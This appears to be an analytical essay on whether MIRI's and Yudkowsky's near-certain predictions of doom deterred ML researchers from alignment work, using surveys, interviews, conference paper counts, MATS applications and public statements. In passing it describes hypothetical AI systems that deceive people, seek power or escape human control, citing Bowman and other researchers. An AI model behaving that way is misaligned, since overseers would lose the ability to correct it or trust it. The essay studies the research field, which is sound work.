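Some readers were scathing. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another, apparently responding to Aschenbrenner, compared his projections to the idea that a computer with as many transistors as the brain has neurons must be as intelligent as a person. These readers objected mainly to weak evidence and to extending trends too far. They might have reacted the same way to an optimistic forecast that used the same methods.

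Field thinks that people's opinions barely moved because they belong to stable worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. That may be right, but his experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, a difference must be at least about 0.85 standard deviations for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Fear appeals in health campaigns have an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, so Field could easily have missed an effect that size in either direction. His passages also took less than five minutes to read, and he didn't check whether any change lasted.

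Only one of these studies used a speaker from MIRI. The Harvard audience that began with a median estimate of about 50 percent had come to hear Soares give a 13-minute talk in March 2026, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a longer discussion. Kestin and Soares matched the before-and-after survey answers of 89 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 29 of them raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The median rose to about 70 percent. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments beforehand.

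| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

ML researchers are hard to place in this table. They know a lot about AI, but many know little about the arguments for existential risk, and the survey asked only about knowledge of the arguments. If they reacted like newcomers, a blunt speaker from MIRI could raise their concern. If their technical knowledge made them react like the self-described experts, the speaker would have little effect or might slightly reduce their concern. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing makes language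 models easier to align.

Ten people are too few to show that experts differ. If each of them had the same 22 percent chance of moving upward as those who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8 percent chance that none of them did. The survey also had no control group, the speaker was one of its authors, and some of the self-selected audience may have felt pressure to agree with him afterwards. No one asked the attendees whether they wanted to work on alignment. So the results show that a talk by MIRI's president needn't put off a willing audience, but not how an ordinary ML department would react.

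### What people in AI safety think puts others off

Some AI safety researchers blame Yudkowsky for giving the field a bad image. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Six thought the field could communicate better, and four thought some voices were too extreme or weird. Their examples included Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong and the protests organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Two complained that jargon such as "p(doom)" can make the community seem like a cult.

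At least one interviewee, the ML professor David Krueger, explicitly rejected the worry about extreme views. He thought that people in AI safety were too afraid of sensational statements such as "AI might take over". He considered such statements good for getting attention and explaining the danger clearly.

More of the interviewees, nine, complained that the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, including Yudkowsky's. Alex Turner criticised arguments that were very long, very abstract and "not based on any empirical experience". The ML researchers in Gates and Burns's study wrote something similar, although they had read nothing by Yudkowsky for the study. A less pessimistic version of *AGI Ruin* might therefore still annoy many ML researchers if it contained no more experiments than the original.

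McLean's interviewees were guessing about other people's reactions. All of them already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and McLean had asked them specifically about mistakes. Not every subject came up in every interview, so "four" is a minimum, and the other thirteen didn't necessarily disagree. Nobody from MIRI was available to take part, which McLean considers a serious gap because several interviewees criticised the institute. Many interviewees had spent years talking to researchers outside the field, so their opinions are some evidence, but they can't show how many people Yudkowsky put off.

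By 2025, some prominent ML researchers were describing frightening possibilities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One researcher at a leading company said that "singularity" was a good word, although it was mocked. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

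The interviewers looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or attended related workshops, and only 25 of the 182 they invited agreed to take part, so the participants were not typical ML researchers. But they were discussing a danger that would come from automating their own jobs, and they could see how it might happen from the coding tools they used. Field and colleagues didn't compare this argument with others, so it is a guess that researchers accept alarming claims more easily when they can follow the mechanism in their own work.

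### An experiment on the number itself

An experiment could separate the effect of near-certainty from the effects of style and reputation. Researchers would give ML authors the same two-page account of the danger, varying only the author's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which would be 5, 50 or 99 percent. Each estimate would refer to the same event and conditions, for example human extinction if developers build superintelligence with present methods. To avoid deceiving anyone, three people who hold those estimates could write the account together, and each version would give the estimate of one unnamed co-author.

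The text would need to include experimental evidence so that a dislike of philosophy didn't hide the effect of the doom estimate. Participants would say how worried they were, how much they trusted the author's judgement, and whether they wanted to see a list of alignment problems in their own area. The explanations in the debate predict different results for the 99 percent and 50 percent versions.

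| Explanation | Worry about AI | Trust in the author | Interest in alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certainty seems like unfalsifiable fatalism | No higher | Lower | Lower |
| Near-certainty shows conviction | Higher | Higher | No lower |
| Near-certainty makes the problem seem hopeless | Higher | No lower | Lower |
| Researchers stay away for unrelated reasons | Either | Either | Little change |

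The 5 percent version would show whether any loss of interest came from near-certainty in particular. If interest were highest at 50 percent, researchers would seem to be drawn to a problem whose outcome they could influence. If it fell steadily from 5 to 99 percent, they would seem to dislike high estimates in general.

The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the organisers want to detect. Comparing two versions takes about 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people per version, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 people per version, or 525 for three versions. That difference would be about a third of a point on the 7-point scale that Gates and Burns used.

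The organisers would have to send about 5,250 invitations if one in ten people responded, which may be optimistic. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5 percent of the conference authors invited to an earlier study responded, and at that rate the organisers would need more than 10,500 invitations. At Arkose's rate of 2.3 percent, they would need about 22,800, slightly more than the roughly 20,000 that AI Impacts sent in 2023. The invitation should describe the subject only as the future of AI, as Gates's did, because mentioning extinction would attract people who already had strong opinions about it.

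Rarer outcomes would require a larger sample. If 10 percent of one group and 5 percent of another asked for the list of problems, detecting the difference reliably would take about 430 people in each group. The organisers would also have to ask what participants had already heard about p(doom) and MIRI, because one changed sentence may have little effect on someone who has known Yudkowsky's views for years.

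## Whether engagement with alignment fell or grew after April 2022

Engagement with alignment grew after April 2022 in all three senses. Researchers now publish many more papers on it, more people apply to learn the work, and well-known scientists have signed a warning about extinction. Yudkowsky's pessimism didn't stop this growth, but it may have slowed it. ChatGPT, better models, new money and the public warnings of Hinton and Bengio all came in the same years and could have hidden such an effect.

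### Papers at the main conferences

The most complete record of who does the research comes from NeurIPS, ICML and a third large ML conference, ICLR. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 as AI safety papers, based on titles and abstracts. The category includes protection against misuse as well as alignment in the strict sense, and its boundaries are fuzzy.

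| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2022 figure is effectively a baseline, because ICLR and ICML had stopped taking submissions before April 1 that year and NeurIPS stopped in May, so few authors had time to start or drop a project in response to the "Death with Dignity" post. Any early deterrent effect should have appeared in 2023. If the share had kept growing at its 2020–2022 rate, the conferences would have accepted about 74 safety papers that year, and at its 2019–2022 rate, about 90. They accepted 101, so there is no sign of a dip. But the two projections differ by 16 papers,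 and a post that deterred one author in ten would have removed about that many or fewer, so this comparison could miss an effect of that size.

Most of the growth came from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16 percent) did. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the result much. However, the count doesn't record seniority, and many of the new authors could be students who had never worked in another field.

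Researchers also didn't need to believe in doom to write these papers. Of the papers, 657 are about interpretability and 457 are about alignment training, which both have commercial uses, while only 34 are about scheming and deception.

Estimates of the number of people working on safety full time show slower growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety research grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and non-technical work from 100 to 500. The non-technical growth could reflect people who accepted MIRI's argument taking up policy and campaigning, but governments had also begun to regulate AI, which created jobs for people who had never heard of MIRI. One reader calculated that technical safety staff were growing more slowly than the staff of companies making AI more capable. Safety could therefore have become a smaller part of the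 industry while its share of conference papers rose.

Interest was already growing before the post. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a count of alignment preprints and forum posts, which rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, with forum posts growing much faster. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes a workshop that tried to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. NeurIPS hosted another safety workshop at the end of 2022. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* lists among its topics stopping AI agents from pursuing unintended subgoals, which is close to one of MIRI's oldest concerns. By 2024, *You should go to ML conferences* called parts of alignment "completely mainstream" and counted about a third of ICML's best-paper awards as relevant to safety.

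### Applications to MATS

MATS, a fellowship that pairs people who want to do safety research with experienced mentors, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the summer of 2022, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, and MIRI was among the organisations that supplied mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in late 2025, reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years.

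That figure is plausible, but it includes unfinished applications. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022, which implies a little over 90 applicants. In summer 2025, 1,454 people completed an application and perhaps 2,400 started one, so the increase was about 15-fold counting only completed applications, or 25-fold counting all those started.

Most of this growth happened early. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, in 2024, and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026, with drops to 878 and 1,296 in between. Applications therefore nearly doubled in two years, which is still fast but much less than a twentyfold rise.

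Few of the applicants are established researchers. The share with doctoral-level education rose from 20 percent in the sixth cohort to 28 percent in the ninth. It then dropped to 8 percent in the tenth, but a quarter of that cohort's applicants don't appear under any of the four education levels, so a change in the form may explain the drop. Applications mostly reflect what people at the start of their careers want to do, since a professor who takes up alignment doesn't need a fellowship.

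*How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* explains that for summer 2023 MATS also advertised on Twitter and through a popular YouTube channel, and put more effort into reaching student groups, though it had not yet seen a large influx from this outreach. The fellowship had also become a way into some of the best-paid jobs in technology. In a discussion in late 2025, one critic worried that it was attracting people who didn't care much about existential risk. A defender of MATS answered that most fellows understood the risk, but agreed that many mentors mainly wanted people who could run ML experiments.

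### Signatures in 2023 and 2026

The extinction statement of May 30, 2023 is the clearest public sign of support from ML researchers. It says "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and David Silver, one of the scientists behind AlphaGo.

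Not all the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* were ML researchers. Of the first 50 names, 29 have the label "AI Scientists", and those 29 include heads of companies and people who already worked on alignment. The list puts the most prominent names first, so the first 50 aren't a representative sample. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 published researchers to its survey that autumn. Even if all 350 signatories had been among them, they would have made up less than 2 percent. The statement's organisers presumably never approached most of the others, so their absence from the list can't be counted as a refusal to sign.

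Yudkowsky signed too, as Sullivan noted in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*. His support evidently didn't stop Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others from signing, although some may not have known he would be on the list. The statement was also easy to agree with because it gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 99 percent can both sign it honestly.

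The organisers thought many experts were worried but reluctant to say so, and wanted signatories to see how many others shared their concern. PBS reported that an academic who helped promote the statement, apparently David Krueger, used to be mocked for worrying about existential risk. If fear of ridicule had kept people quiet, some of the apparent growth in concern after 2022 was older concern that had become safe to express.

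In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They asked only for the means to slow down, which is less than the title of Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) suggests, and their statement never mentions extinction. It followed a security incident involving AI models, so recent events are a more obvious cause of it than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2022.

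That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training large models there and at OpenAI. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". Researchers at several companies then gave their own warnings. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in the survey Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop frontier development. So ML researchers have moved towards some of MIRI's conclusions, but many who express concern don't claim that doom is nearly certain.

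### Why growth doesn't show that the pessimism was harmless

Judging the post's effect requires comparing the field with what it would have been if Yudkowsky had never published it. Suppose the post and the later doom estimates permanently put off one in ten potential authors. Without that loss, the conferences would have accepted about 1,110 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999, and the share would have been 9.3 percent instead of 8.3, so the table would show large growth in either case.

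Several other causes were strong enough to hide an effect of that size. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave every ML researcher a system whose faults they could examine firsthand. Funding followed, and Transformer reports that a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and AIwire (2023) quotes his warning that "These things are getting smarter than us." In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he says the biggest change of recent years is that people who are "hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous. In the same article, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner says researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did.

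The eight months between the post and ChatGPT are the best period to look for an effect, because most of these other causes came later. ICLR 2023 closed submissions in September 2022, so a count of safety papers there would be more informative than the yearly totals. The count would still leave out anyone who decided in April not to start a two-year project.

Some patterns would have pointed to harm even while the field was growing. The table compares four of them with what happened.

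| Pattern that would suggest harm | What happened |
|---|---|
| Safety papers stall in the first year after the post | Their share rose from 1.0 to 1.5 percent |
| People close to MIRI's community take up the work more slowly than outsiders | From 2019 to 2026, papers linked to safety organisations increased about 30-fold and the others about 200-fold |
| Researchers name the pessimism as their reason for staying away | No prominent ML researcher is known to have done so |
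| Researchers who join take care to distance themselves from MIRI | At least two well-known professors did |

The second pattern is what one would expect whenever a subject spreads beyond a small group of specialists, though it seems to implicate the post because people near the safety community were the most likely to have read it. Both increases also start from five papers or fewer. The third is weak evidence, since people rarely announce why they didn't change fields. The fourth is worth examining more closely, because both professors explained their decisions within months of the post.

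### How Bowman and Aaronson came to alignment

Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University who works on language models, was worried about AI before the post appeared. In 2021 he circulated a paper arguing that his colleagues often understated what these models could do. He also wrote that year that a large majority of active researchers in his field seemed unaware of the arguments about AI risk. In 2022 he started an alignment research group with about a dozen researchers and asked others who worked on language to consider doing the same.

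Bowman began with two facts his readers could check, that models had matched people on most of the tests the field took seriously in 2018 and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had useful abilities nobody had designed. He then argued that a sufficiently capable system might deceive people or seek power, and that nobody could inspect such a system's reasoning well enough to rule this out. He gave no probability of catastrophe. He considered a worldwide halt to the relevant research but preferred to make the systems safe. He pointed readers to open problems that "look like NLP research", to employers and to a funder.

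He also imagined a reader asking whether this was really about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or "Those Weird Rationalists". He replied that a "confusing mess of communities" had some part in the field's history, but that the premise was worth taking seriously regardless. He evidently expected these associations to put his colleagues off. He didn't mention Yudkowsky or near-certain doom, so his answer is evidence of a general image problem. He acknowledged that contact with effective altruists had brought some of the ideas to his attention, so the same communities had also helped to recruit him.

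In June 2022, Scott Aaronson announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of alignment. In *OpenAI!*, he called Yudkowsky "resigned and fatalistic" based on *AGI Ruin*, which had come out two weeks earlier. So at least one distinguished computer scientist saw Yudkowsky's position as fatalistic and joined the field anyway. The timing limits what this proves, because he had probably settled most of the arrangements with OpenAI before he read *AGI Ruin*.

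Aaronson wrote that he had become more optimistic about alignment as Yudkowsky lost hope, because his former student Christiano and others had begun to build a mathematical theory and systems such as GPT-3 finally allowed researchers to test their ideas. Readers of his blog had earlier asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, and he had answered that he needed a technical question he might be able to solve, since he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on things out of duty. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to him.

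In an update the next day, Aaronson admitted that he had also waited for the subject to become respectable. He could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades while mainstream science opposed them, so he thought the right time to join a fringe subject was when it had a visible path into the mainstream. This suggests how extreme pessimism could do harm even if it discourages none of its readers. If it makes alignment look less respectable, people like Aaronson will wait longer to join, and they may give the lack of good problems as their reason.

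That November, Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* divided the field into an Orthodox branch, led by Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a Reform branch, his own. He wrote that Reformers study existing systems, worry as much about human misuse as about rogue AI, and want mainstream scientists on their side. His impression was that they included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences between the branches, but the probability of doom wasn't among them until a commenter suggested adding it. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that half of the list misrepresented the Orthodox, who he said would love to have mainstream science on board but doubted it would move fast enough.

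Two other computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, had just independently published an essay with a similar outlook. So by the end of 2022, a researcher who found MIRI's certainty absurd could work on alignment with people who didn't share it. MIRI's reputation seems to have affected how Bowman and Aaronson described their work more than whether they did it. But both joined the field, so their cases can't show how many others it put off.

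### What still separates the two communities

Transformer's report shows that the suspicion lasted well beyond 2022. Krueger, by then a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Confident predictions of doom probably contribute to that impression, but neither she nor Krueger mentions them. Saphra also called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said that universities had plenty of interested students.

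Most of the obstacles Transformer describes have little to do with pessimism. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and many academics feel their work matters less without access to them. Government agencies fund little alignment research, so the field depends on a small circle of donors, most of them connected with effective altruism. Researchers in that circle often live and socialise together in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine was criticising a network it belongs to.

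Publishing habits also keep the two groups apart. In 2023 Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities had told him they didn't submit to ML conferences because they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write ML papers, or were too busy. Some also feel that time is short. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing. That attitude comes from expecting AI soon, and a person can have it while thinking that things will probably go well.

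Krueger did connect overconfidence with lost credibility. He wrote that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which people are very confident despite knowing little. The examples in Transformer are about how AIs would reason, not the odds of extinction. Still, an academic who already holds this opinion of the forum is unlikely to see its founder's 99.5 percent estimate as a sign of knowledge.

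The field is also divided. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two largely parallel tracks, one concerned with deceptive systems and existential risk and the other with present harms such as bias. Aaronson noticed the same split in 2022, when he found the two groups "at each other's throats". An ML researcher who cares about present harms may therefore already do work that would help with alignment, yet not want to associate with people who describe their work as alignment.

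Some prominent ML researchers have dismissed the predictions of doom outright. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the extinction statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. That month he wrote on Twitter that the most common reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". He worked at Meta, none of whose leaders signed, so his employer's interests may have influenced him, but he had long argued that existing AI was far too limited to be a threat. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had similarly compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That was seven years before the post, so Yudkowsky's talk of dying with dignity can't have started the ridicule, although it may have given critics an easier target.
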